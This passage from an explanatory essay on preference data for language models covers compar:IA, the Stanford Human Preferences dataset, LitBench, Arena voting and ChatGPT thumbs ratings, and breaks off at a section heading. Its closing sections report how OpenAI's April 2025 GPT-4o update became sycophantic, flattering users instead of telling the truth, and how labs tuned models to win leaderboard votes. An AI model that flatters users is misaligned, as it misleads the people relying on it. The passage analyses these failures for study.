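The French government's compar:IA comes fairly close to this. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and can vote for the better one before the site reveals which models wrote them. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site opened to the public in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. It offered no pay, rankings or badges, so points are evidently not essential, although visitors get free use of more than 100 models. A later section covers this exchange of votes for a free service.

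compar:IA was still releasing new data in July 2026, so it has already lasted about twice as long as OpenAssistant. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the July release contained about 208,000 reactions, and draws from them 137,293 clear votes on French conversations.

The site doesn't require an account, so nobody can tell how many visitors return. By February 2026 it had counted more than 300,000 visitors, who had cast less than one vote each on average. It seems to last by attracting new people. Schools and universities use it widely and have new classes each year, although students who vote during a lesson aren't quite volunteers. Pix, a French online platform for digital skills, has added the site to its AI course and expected to bring it more than 1.5 million students in 2026.

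The government also pays to run the models, which OpenAssistant struggled to keep doing. Early in the government's project, companies such as Google and OVH donated credits for this. The project now pays for it with funding from the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate.

### Fresh labels and dull ones

Even a steady supply of votes may be too small, or too thinly spread, to train a particular model. compar:IA's 250,000 votes average under 4,000 a week, compared with about 100,000 comparisons a week for Llama 2. If visitors' votes were spread evenly over the 104 models available in February 2026, each model would appear in fewer than 80 a week, nearly always against a model from another developer. The votes are recent, but almost no developer can use them as on-policy data. The terms of many models, including all the proprietary ones, also forbid training on their answers.

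A developer could instead ask volunteers to compare two versions of its own model. At four minutes per comparison, collecting data at Llama 2's pace would take about 6,700 hours of work a week. If the two-minute guess above is right, the total time OpenAssistant's volunteers gave would cover about three weeks of that. A small research group that needs 1,000 labels a month would need only about 67 hours of work a month, which a few dozen committed people could supply for as long as they cared about the model.

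It is harder to get volunteers to do tasks they don't enjoy. OpenAssistant received tens of thousands more prompts than it could use and had to steer volunteers towards other tasks with points and weighted selection. It also advised them in its guidelines to skip a rating when they couldn't judge whether an answer was correct. This was sensible, but because too many skips stopped a conversation tree, it tends to remove the hard questions that developers now hire experts for.

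compar:IA has a different problem with specialised work. Because it may publish every conversation, people are reluctant to enter anything confidential, and Termignon and colleagues expect law, healthcare and company business to be under-represented. They suggest separate sites for professionals, with selected participants and restricted access. Those might work for a profession that wants better models for its own use, but the organisers would have to recruit and check the participants, which is much of what a data vendor charges for.

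## Stanford Human Preferences: reusing votes on forum posts

OpenAssistant and compar:IA had to bring people to a new website to judge answers. Forum readers already vote answers up or down on Reddit, a collection of topic forums called subreddits, and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They vote because they care about the subject, and some know it professionally. A developer can turn these votes into preference pairs without paying anyone to judge.

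The drawback is that the developer can't choose what the voters judge or why, because people voted for their own reasons on texts that other people had written for human readers. Researchers have tried using such votes for initial training before human labels, as a replacement for those labels, and to train a judge of fiction, with very different results.

### Millions of forum pairs before a few hundred human ones

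Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted reward models that could learn from few human comparisons, so they added a training stage called preference model pretraining. A language model learned first from ordinary text, then from millions of pairs built from public websites, and finally from a small set of pairs for the task at hand.

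They built the pairs from three sources:

- **Stack Exchange, 5.8 million pairs.** Each answer got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who had asked the question accepted it. Answers with a negative vote total got −1. The researchers then paired two answers to the same question that had different scores.
- **Reddit, 1.1 million pairs.** They took two comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and marked the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They used only subreddits that they thought had good content.
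- **Wikipedia, 1.4 million pairs.** When an editor had undone suspected vandalism, they marked the restored text as better than the vandalised one.

The logarithm keeps small differences in upvotes from producing a label. Answers with 30 and 33 upvotes both score 5, so they can't form a pair. Acceptance adds one point, about as much as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 + 1 = 4 and ranks below both.

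At the $1.30 per pair used earlier, 8.3 million human comparisons would have cost about $10.8 million. Forum pairs are worth less than that because the voters were answering a different question from the one a developer would have asked.

To measure their value, Askell and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 or 5,000 pairs from each of seven datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, one test of common sense and five tests of ethical judgement. With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly raised average accuracy in models above roughly a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less.

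They measured the gain in accuracy and did not convert it into a number of labels saved. The conversion depends on how quickly accuracy rises with more labels. If every doubling of the data adds d percentage points, a head start of g points is worth

2^(g/d)

times as many labels. Suppose, purely for illustration, that g is 5 and d is 3. Then 500 pairs do the work of about 1,600. At $1.30 a pair this saves around $1,400, which is hardly worth the engineering. At $25 a pair, roughly what three lawyers' votes would cost at the rates in the first section, it saves about $27,000. Since the gain shrinks as the human dataset grows, the method makes most sense for expensive labels that a developer can afford only in small numbers.

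### Why a forum's ranking can get in the way

The model became more accurate when the researchers discarded some of the information in the pairs. They replaced each original pair, which trained the model to score answer A above answer B, with two new ones: A labelled "good" beats A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" beats B labelled "good". The model then learns which texts are good or bad without learning a detailed ranking. After fine-tuning, this version was on average 5 percentage points more accurate with 500 pairs and 2 points more accurate with 5,000.

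The researchers suspected that a model trained on ordinary forum pairs learns the forum's ranking so firmly that it has to unlearn it later. They tested this with 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order, training models first on scrambled versions of the order and then on the correct one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples a model needed to learn the correct order. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, these models learned more slowly than a model with no pretraining.

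Training on votes can therefore do harm if the forum's ranking differs enough from the one a developer wants. The researchers also had to train the model to reproduce the better text in each pair. Without this, forum pretraining helped when there were few human pairs but left the model worse off as the number of pairs grew. They suspected that a model trained only to pick the better text learns shallow cues, such as length.

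### A later comment with a higher score

Early comments have more time to collect votes, so raw vote counts are a flawed measure of preference. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford dealt with this in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. One comment counts as preferred to another on the same post only if it is newer and has a higher score.

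Suppose someone asks a question at noon and gets three answers. The dataset's builders could see the times and scores, but not how many people read each comment:

| Comment | Posted | Score | Readers (unknown to the builders) | Points per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12:05 | 40 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Y | 14:05 | 90 | 1,500 | 6 |
| Z | 18:05 | 25 | 500 | 5 |

Y has a higher score than X although it was posted two hours later, so the rule keeps the pair and marks Y as preferred. X has a higher score than Z but was posted six hours earlier, so the rule discards that pair. The raw scores would have given it the wrong label, because readers who saw Z liked it more than twice as much as readers who saw X liked X. The rule also discards the pair of Y and Z. The raw scores would have labeled that pair correctly, but the builders had no way to know that.

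The reasoning is simple if we treat a comment's score s as its number of readers v times its appeal q, the average points per reader. For the pair that the rule keeps,

q(Y) / q(X) = [s(Y) / s(X)] × [v(X) / v(Y)].

Y has the higher score, so the first bracket is greater than 1. If the earlier comment had at least as many readers, the second bracket is at least 1, so Y must have the greater appeal. For X and Z, one bracket is above 1 and the other is below 1, so we can't tell from the scores alone which comment has the greater appeal.

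(One line of Stanford's documentation gives the rule backwards, requiring the preferred comment to be the earlier one. The introduction and the description of the data fields both give the version above.)

### What the timing rule leaves in

The rule removes the advantage of arriving early, but a later comment can still end up with more readers because Reddit usually shows highly rated comments near the top. If Y gets a few quick votes and moves above X, most later visitors may read Y and never reach X. Then v(Y) is larger than v(X), and the argument fails.

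Scores are also public while people vote. Stanford's documentation cites a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues, which found that a high score makes further upvotes more likely. According to the documentation, the labels may differ from those the same readers would give if they voted independently. Extra votes help in the first section's voting model because each annotator judges alone, so a hundred Reddit votes influenced by earlier ones contain much less information than a hundred independent votes.

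Some labels also depend on a single vote. A comment starts with 1 point, and the dataset includes comments with 2 or more, so a later comment with 3 points counts as preferred to an earlier one with 2.

Above all, people upvote comments for reasons other than helpfulness. In the dataset's own example, from a cooking subreddit, someone asks how to take apart ten pounds of raspberries, down to the individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue and has a score of 340. Another, posted two seconds earlier, explains that raspberry stains on a dress will fade. The dataset correctly labels the enzyme comment as preferred, and the two-second gap gave neither comment a meaningful head start. But the comment about stains scored 166 without answering the question. If the only other reply had been a useful one that was posted earlier and scored 100, the dataset would have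 marked the comment about stains as preferred.

To limit such problems, the builders picked subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value helpful answers with some basis in fact. They left out edited posts, adult content, and comments by moderators or by the person who asked the question. Because Reddit makes it hard to get more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, they searched for posts similar to those and collected up to 7,500 per subreddit. Most of the questions are therefore popular.

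They also took at most 50 comments from each post. Fifty comments could give 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, although the timing rule and the other conditions leave far fewer. As with InstructGPT's rankings, the same text appears in many pairs, so a reward model can easily memorise it. Stanford recommends a single pass through the data and suggests using only a few pairs from each post, chosen from those where one comment has at least twice the other's score. On the cooking data, a model trained on this smaller selection was more accurate on close pairs and about as good on the rest.

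A reward model trained on all of SHP predicts the preferred comment in 72 to 73% of the test pairs, and in 65 to 80% within individual subreddits. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate, but the model's figure only measures how well it predicts Reddit scores. The documentation warns that a model trained on one subreddit, such as cooking, does poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars. A reward model used to train an assistant would have to generalise much further than that. The documentation adds that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

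### SHP made assistants worse

Banerjee and colleagues tested that jump as part of their comparison of human and AI labels. They trained Olmo, Llama and Qwen models first to imitate the preferred comments and then with DPO on the pairs. In all three families, the models trained on SHP stopped improving or got worse with more data, and their win rates fell below the model's win rate before either step.

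Results improved steadily with HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines to compare answers from AI assistants, so the problem was not human data in general. The paper puts Anthropic's helpfulness data in between, though according to its appendix the researchers used that dataset only for evaluation.

SHP did far worse than HelpSteer3 in every family, even after filtering. The filtered data came from four subreddits with well-structured questions, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, and included only one pair from each post. The preferred comment also had to have more than twice the other's score.

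Banerjee and colleagues suggest three explanations. Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and the customs of a community as well as helpfulness. The texts are forum comments, so a model that imitates them learns a style that the judge doesn't reward. The models trained on SHP also wrote answers of very uneven length, perhaps because the comments gave them no consistent example to follow. Half of their answers had 81 tokens or fewer, but the average was 244, so some must have been very long.

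They conclude that the votes are probably at fault, not the topics, since filtering by topic didn't help. But this doesn't follow, because the filters didn't change the style of the comments. A philosopher's comment with twice as many points as its rival is still a Reddit comment, and the first stage of training teaches the model to write like one. Even if the votes were quite good, the models would still have learned to sound like forum users. The researchers also applied all three filters together, so their results can't show the effect of each one.

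The test also put forum-style answers at a disadvantage. An AI judge compared each model's answer with one from Anthropic's dataset that an assistant had written and a worker had preferred. A blunt two-line reply might satisfy the person who asked and still lose to a polite, complete answer. On a sample of 50 helpfulness comparisons, the judge agreed with two of the paper's authors 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. The judge's preferences are therefore not especially unusual, and people who want an assistant may also dislike the forum style. But the result is better evidence about training an assistant to imitate Reddit than about whether Reddit votes contain useful information.

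The researchers counted SHP at $1.30 per pair, the same as other human data, although anyone can download it for free. Counting it as free would not change the conclusion, because even free data isn't worth using if it makes the model worse.

Later training may partly explain why forum pretraining helped in the earlier work but SHP failed in the 2026 study. Askell and colleagues used forum pairs to prepare a reward model, then corrected it with pairs from the task they cared about. The 2026 study had no such correction after training on SHP. The earlier models also only had to judge texts, so they never had to write like forum users.

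### Stories, where readers vote for what the developer wants

Reddit votes work much better for fiction. On the subreddit r/WritingPrompts, one person posts an idea and others reply with short stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned the votes on these stories into 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 or later.

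They used SHP's timing rule and added several filters. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and could not exceed 2,048 tokens. The two scores had to differ by at least 25%, which rules out most labels that depend on one or two voters. The longer story was still preferred in 65% of the pairs, so a reward model could have done fairly well by counting words. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

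Reward models trained on these pairs picked the more popular story 78% of the time. The best general-purpose AI judge tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked it 73% of the time, and smaller open models did only a little better than guessing. These results are from 2025, and newer judges may well have closed the gap. Even so, the reward models' cost is attractive, since training the largest took about a day on a machine with eight ordinary data-centre GPUs.

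Fein and colleagues also measured how much the filters mattered, using a small model with a billion parameters. Ignoring the time of posting gave them 395,000 pairs, but accuracy levelled off at 65%. Using the timing rule without the length correction and the other quality filters gave them 1.03 million pairs, but accuracy levelled off at 70%, and in most cases the model strongly favoured the longer story. The smaller set, with all the filters applied, did better than either. This comparison somewhat overstates the filters' benefit, because the researchers built the test pairs with the same rules, which put models trained on differently selected pairs at some disadvantage.

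A second test avoids this problem, since it used neither Reddit stories nor Reddit votes. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers judged each pair. They chose the story the reward model had scored highest 57% of the time and the other story 41%. The best AI judge did no better than chance.

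The votes taught the reward model a little about judging stories written by AI. The favourite and the reject came from opposite ends of a ranking of 64, so a very good judge should have separated them more clearly. The 57% is also imprecise because it comes from only 40 prompts. Part of the loss probably comes from the switch from human to AI authors. Human writers on Reddit differ in ways that two models from one company may not, and the reward model had never seen a pair that differed only in the ways those models do.

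The votes also matched what they were meant to measure more closely than in SHP. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist, a clever punchline or some wordplay, while many losers felt dry or confusing. A joke that wins votes for a reply about raspberries makes the label misleading, but a joke may be exactly what the reader of a short story wants. Votes from the same platform, with the same timing rule, can therefore measure entertainment decently even though they measure helpfulness poorly.

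Researchers still use these pairs. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models with human-written critiques, includes them in its training data and tests its models on the 2,480 held-out comparisons.

### Keeping the text and ignoring the votes

A developer can also leave the votes out and use what people wrote. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, call their method PUGC. Suppose someone has written online that a cast-iron pan gives steak a better crust than a grill or an oven. The method has five steps:

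1. A language model reads the text and writes a question that it could answer, such as "What is the best way to cook a steak?"
2. The same model checks that the text contains enough information to answer the question, and drops it if not.
3. The model in training writes several answers without seeing the text.
4. A reward model scores the answers, using the original text as a reference.
5. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair.

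The last three steps avoid SHP's style problem because both answers in each pair come from the model being trained. The pairs are therefore on-policy, and the model never has to imitate a forum comment.

Tan and colleagues applied this to about 60,000 texts and trained a version of Mistral 7B with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same model on answers to 60,000 questions from a public collection. The same reward model scored these answers, but without any reference text. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for length. On this benchmark, the first model won 35.9% of the time and the second 26.6%, up from 17.1% before training. With a weaker starting model, the advantage was only two points, 17.6% against 15.6%.

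These two models were trained on different questions as well as different scores, so the reference texts may not explain the whole gap. The researchers therefore checked the scoring separately. When they averaged eight scores for each answer, the reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 55% of 202 pairs of answers without the reference text and 66% with it. The text seems to help, although GPT-4 Turbo's choices may differ from those of human readers.

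It is less clear that the method helps because the texts express preferences. A text about steak mostly serves as reference notes for grading the answers. Where it does express a preference, the method treats one writer's taste as correct and may label an answer that recommends the grill as the rejected one. The 60,000 texts are also only loosely "user-generated", since they came from a general training corpus that includes web pages and computer code along with Stack Exchange posts. Filtering the texts for quality made little difference, while using more of them helped a lot.

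The method also needs more computing than reusing votes, because one model has to write the questions and answers and another has to score them. But a developer can use it for any subject people have written about, even if nobody has voted.

### Reviews and citations

Tan and colleagues also tried book reviews from Goodreads, a site where readers rate and discuss books. On questions about books, the model trained on reviews beat the one trained on general texts 26% of the time, lost 19%, and tied the rest. It also did better than a model trained on the same reviews without using them as references for scoring.

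They sensibly used the text of the reviews rather than the star ratings. A reader who gives one novel five stars and another two has compared the novels, but the developer needs comparisons between answers about novels. Votes on which reviews other readers found helpful would be closer to that, though they would have the same problems with timing and visibility as Reddit scores.

Citations have similar problems. Older papers have had longer to collect them, so a developer could borrow SHP's rule and keep only pairs in which the newer paper has more citations. Both papers would have to come from the same field, since some fields cite much more than others. Even then, researchers cite papers for different reasons, including because they are useful, because everyone else cites them, or to disagree with them. Such pairs might help train a model to predict which research ideas will attract attention,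 but they would be a poor guide to which of two explanations a student will understand.

### Checking whether old ratings will transfer

Whether a rating is worth reusing seems to depend on how closely it measures the quality the developer wants and how closely the rated texts resemble those the model will write or judge.

| Use of existing data | Does the rating measure what is wanted? | Do the texts match? | Result |
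|---|---|---|---|
| Forum pairs, followed by pairs from the task | Partly | Partly | Higher accuracy when task labels are scarce |
| SHP as the only data for an assistant | Partly | No | Worse than no training |
| Story votes, tested on Reddit stories | Largely | Yes | 78% accuracy |
| Story votes, tested on AI stories | Largely | Partly | Readers choose the favourite 57% of the time |
| PUGC | Uses no ratings | Yes, the model's own answers | Better than scoring without the texts |

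With so few cases, this is a rough guide. The projects differ in their models, tests and years, and no one has varied the two conditions separately. A useful experiment would be to train a reward model on SHP and have it choose between the assistant's own answers. This would show whether the main problem in the 2026 study was style, in which case the assistant should improve, or the votes, in which case it should get worse again.

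A developer can estimate in advance, at little expense, whether the forum votes will be useful to her. She can train a reward model on the votes, pay people to compare 400 pairs of her own model's answers, and count how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. At $1.30 per pair, the comparisons cost $520, and 400 of them give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Agreement near 50% means the votes are useless for her purpose, even if the reward model predicts forum votes well. Chatbot users, whose ratings the next section covers, at least judge the kind of text the developer wants to improve.

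### Consent and licences

OpenAssistant's volunteers gave the project the right to publish their work, but nobody asked the people whose comments and votes went into SHP for permission. Those people had posted in public, but they did so to give cooking advice or argue about philosophy, and many posted years before anyone trained chatbots this way.

According to Stanford's documentation, the researchers collected the comments under the terms of Reddit's programming interface, without any agreement or direct contact with the company. Under those terms, users own what they write, and Reddit grants a licence to "copy and display" it, which can be revoked and can't be passed on to others. SHP has no formal licence of its own, and its creators take no responsibility for how others use it. A company that wants to train a commercial model on SHP therefore has very little legal basis for doing so.

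By July 2023, Reddit's terms stated more explicitly that they gave no right to train a machine-learning model on users' content without the rights holder's permission. Some countries allow developers to train on public data without that permission. The right to reuse Stack Exchange content is clearer, because its Creative Commons licence lets others reuse it if they credit the authors and share adapted versions on the same terms. Lawyers can still argue about how those conditions apply to a trained model.

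Fein and colleagues were more careful with their test stories than with their training stories. For the test set, they published only the Reddit comments' IDs and a program that fetches the text. If a writer deletes a story, later users can't fetch it, so writers keep some control and the benchmark slowly shrinks. The training stories came from a dataset on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. But its compilers could only license rights they had, and the researchers acknowledge that Reddit users keep the copyright in their comments. Before releasing the data, they asked Reddit what its terms allowed, but they had received no answer when they submitted the paper.

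## Arena votes and ChatGPT's thumbs: ratings given by users

Unlike forum readers, who vote on what other people have written, chatbot users react to a model's own answers, usually while trying to get something done. A developer who records those reactions gets labels for on-policy answers without paying anyone to read them, but gives up control over who judges, what they ask and what standard they apply.

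### How a click becomes a label

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to draft an email to her landlord about a broken boiler. She can give explicit feedback by telling the developer what she thinks of the draft. The developer can also collect implicit feedback by drawing conclusions from what she does next for her own reasons.

| What she does | Extra effort for her | Possible label | Why it may mislead |
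|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two drafts (explicit) | Reading a second draft | A complete preference pair | The drafts may be nearly identical |
| Clicks thumbs up or down (explicit) | One click | A rating of one draft | Few people may click, and for unusual reasons |
| Asks for another draft (implicit) | None | The second beats the first, if she keeps it | She may just want to see an alternative |
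| Edits the draft (implicit) | None | Her version beats the model's | She may have added facts the model couldn't know |
| Accepts a suggested sentence (implicit) | None | The suggestion was good | She may plan to fix it later |

Only the choice between two drafts gives a preference pair directly, and it takes the user the most time. At the reading speed used for Llama 2, a second answer of average length takes about 45 seconds to read. The developer also has to pay for generating it. Lambert shows how noisy this data can be with two answers he received from different test versions of ChatGPT, which were very similar in content. Choices between images are easier to collect. Midjourney shows several pictures for each prompt, and users can compare them at a glance and have to pick one anyway. According to Lambert, such companies fine-tune their models on those picks.

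A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses can't use it without a second answer to compare. The developer can instead train a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up, or use a method such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

It is harder to correct for who clicks. Let s be the share of answers that satisfy the user, u the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs up, and d the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs down. The share of thumbs that point up is then

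su / (su + (1 − s)d).

If 80% of a model's answers satisfy users, and 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users click a thumb, 1,000 answers bring eight thumbs up and eight thumbs down. The measured approval rate is then 50% instead of 80%. This would do little harm if the click rates were the same for every model. But if a new version is so warm that satisfied users click twice as often, its measured approval rises to 67% even though no more users are satisfied.

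### Arena: free models in exchange for votes

Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Visitors pay nothing and can try unreleased models, which appear under code names. France's compar:IA and SEAL Showdown, which Scale AI launched in September 2025, similarly offer free access to models in exchange for votes. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), a Scale product manager says that contributors see free access to models costing hundreds of dollars a month as a perk.

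Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to score whole models instead of single answers. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Arena announced three million votes in April 2025. If it counted them the same way, it has since collected about 1.3 million a week, roughly 13 times Meta's weekly average for Llama 2. At the $1.30 per label used in earlier sections, 82 million votes would have cost $107 million. Not all of them are worth that to a language model developer, because Arena also collects votes on images, videos and websites.

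Arena earns money by selling analysis of the votes. In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, launched AI Evaluations, a service for AI labs and other businesses. Customers get a report on how their models perform with the site's users and representative samples of the feedback. By June 2026 the service had brought the company to $100 million in annualised revenue. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) adds that customers pay by usage, so the income isn't recurring.

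Arena's latest funding round valued the company at $3.1 billion (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, relaying TechCrunch). That is about 31 times the June revenue figure, whereas Mercor's valuation is about seven times its gross revenue. Investors may expect faster growth from Arena, but its valuation also benefits from paying voters nothing, while Mercor pays two thirds of its revenue to the people who do the judging.

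Outsiders can obtain some of the data. In an older version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, with the names of the models. It also said it might release some prompts and answers from users who had consented. In the April 2026 version, Arena promises to share portions of its data periodically. Arena has also released the full history of its leaderboards. Others can use votes and rankings without the text to check Arena's calculations, but not to train a reward model.

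### Who receives the conversations

The developers whose models answer visitors' prompts see much more. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena battles (the site's term for comparisons) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models and so competes with the companies they criticise.

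They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Another 41 models, whose developers had released more than the weights, shared 8.9%. Four practices contributed to the gap:

- Arena showed some models far more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%.
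- Some companies tested many unreleased versions at once. Meta had 27 on the main site before it released Llama 4. When Cohere went from one test version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
- Arena stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public list of retired models had only 47 entries. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear.
- A company that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it. If someone else hosts the model, the developer often has to ask Arena for a sample.

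Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The current version of the paper gives a total close to Arena's figure, 38.6%, made up of 29.7% and 8.9% for two groups of open models. Arena also said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that larger labs simply had more models to test, and that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. The rule may well have been the same for everyone, but it still sent most of the data to companies that already had strong models and many users.

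A company's servers receive the prompts that Arena users send to its model, but not the votes, which preference training also needs. Under a policy published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, a company testing an unreleased model received the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Those votes usually compare the company's model with a competitor's, so only one answer in each pair is on-policy. The company can generate two new answers to an Arena prompt with its own model, but then someone else has to judge them.

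### What training on Arena data gained

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times. Each run used the same settings and about 166,000 examples, but the share from Arena battles varied. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers then tested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

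| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, and most of the gain came with the first 30%. Repeated prompts probably helped. In a sample of Arena traffic that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so a company with one month's prompts has already seen some of those its models will be tested on the next month.

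Arena fairly objected that a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes can't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a test can rank ordinary models accurately and still overrate one trained on the same kind of prompt.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of the votes. It used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so the gain may have come from familiar prompts or from good answers to copy. A better test of the votes would train two models on the same Arena prompts and answers, one with the visitors' votes and the other with shuffled votes.

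Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model can learn to write much more useful answers without getting better at multiple-choice questions. The results could reflect narrow tuning for Arena or a real improvement that MMLU doesn't measure.

The disagreement is then about whether Arena's visitors want what other users want. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) writes in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena* that the organisers see access to the data as good because it helps companies optimise for millions of people's preferences. He proposes releasing all of it, which would give every developer the same advantage but wouldn't make the visitors more typical. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented among Arena's users, and that one release of 33,000 conversations contained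 dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

### Choosing a winner in private

A company can also use the votes without training on them, by entering several versions of a model and releasing the one that visitors liked best. Part of the winner's lead will be luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped.

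Both are right, and the margins of error show how much luck can add. A margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good entries will score on average 20 points too high, or two standard deviations. That would raise its expected share of votes from 50% to only 53%, but it could lift the model past several rivals on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues' simulations give much larger gains (about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another). Arena replies that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. It estimates a gain of 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and expects new votes after release to remove the error.

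New votes won't remove the part of the lead that reflects visitors' taste. Arena sees this part as real improvement and welcomes the site's role in helping companies find their best model. Willison complained that the organisers' first response to the paper avoided the issue, since a company that can hide its other scores has a strong reason to cater to voters' taste.

Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which the Arena's organisers said that Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. The organisers then added the version that the public could download. Surge AI reports that the experimental version responded to the question "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer.

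### Votes from people who don't check

Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells expert labels, so it has an interest in finding fault with free ones. The figure is also suspiciously high, since guessing would produce only 50% disagreement, and even Anthropic's lightly supervised workers agreed with researchers on 63% of pairs. The result depends heavily on which votes Surge chose and how it treated ties.

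Its explanation is more convincing than its number. Surge argues that voters reward answers that look competent, including answers with invented facts, because checking takes time and nobody pays them for it. A small calculation shows when this would spoil the result. Suppose a share c of voters check the facts and always choose the correct answer, while the others choose it with probability q because they judge by appearance. The correct answer receives

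c + (1 − c)q

of the votes. If the wrong answer looks better and q is 40%, at least one voter in six has to check for the correct answer to win. With one in ten checking, it gets 46% and loses.

ChatGPT's users have even less reason to check, since they often ask because they don't know the answer. They also judge replies to their own prompts. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should label the answers. Someone who has described her business plan may prefer the reply that praises it. Models that learn from such choices can become sycophantic, meaning they flatter users or agree with them instead of telling the truth.

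### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains updates to its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

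The April update combined several changes, including the use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

An invented example shows how one signal can weaken another without anyone touching it. Suppose training combines two scores, with a weight w on the thumbs:

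total = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score.

An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w = 0.2, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.84 to 0.66. At w = 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

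OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the flattery when combined with the others. It saw some cases in which memory made the flattery worse but had no evidence of a general effect. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither explanation shows that thumbs alone would have produced the same model. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish a training run in which the thumbs signal was the only change.

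### Why the tests looked good

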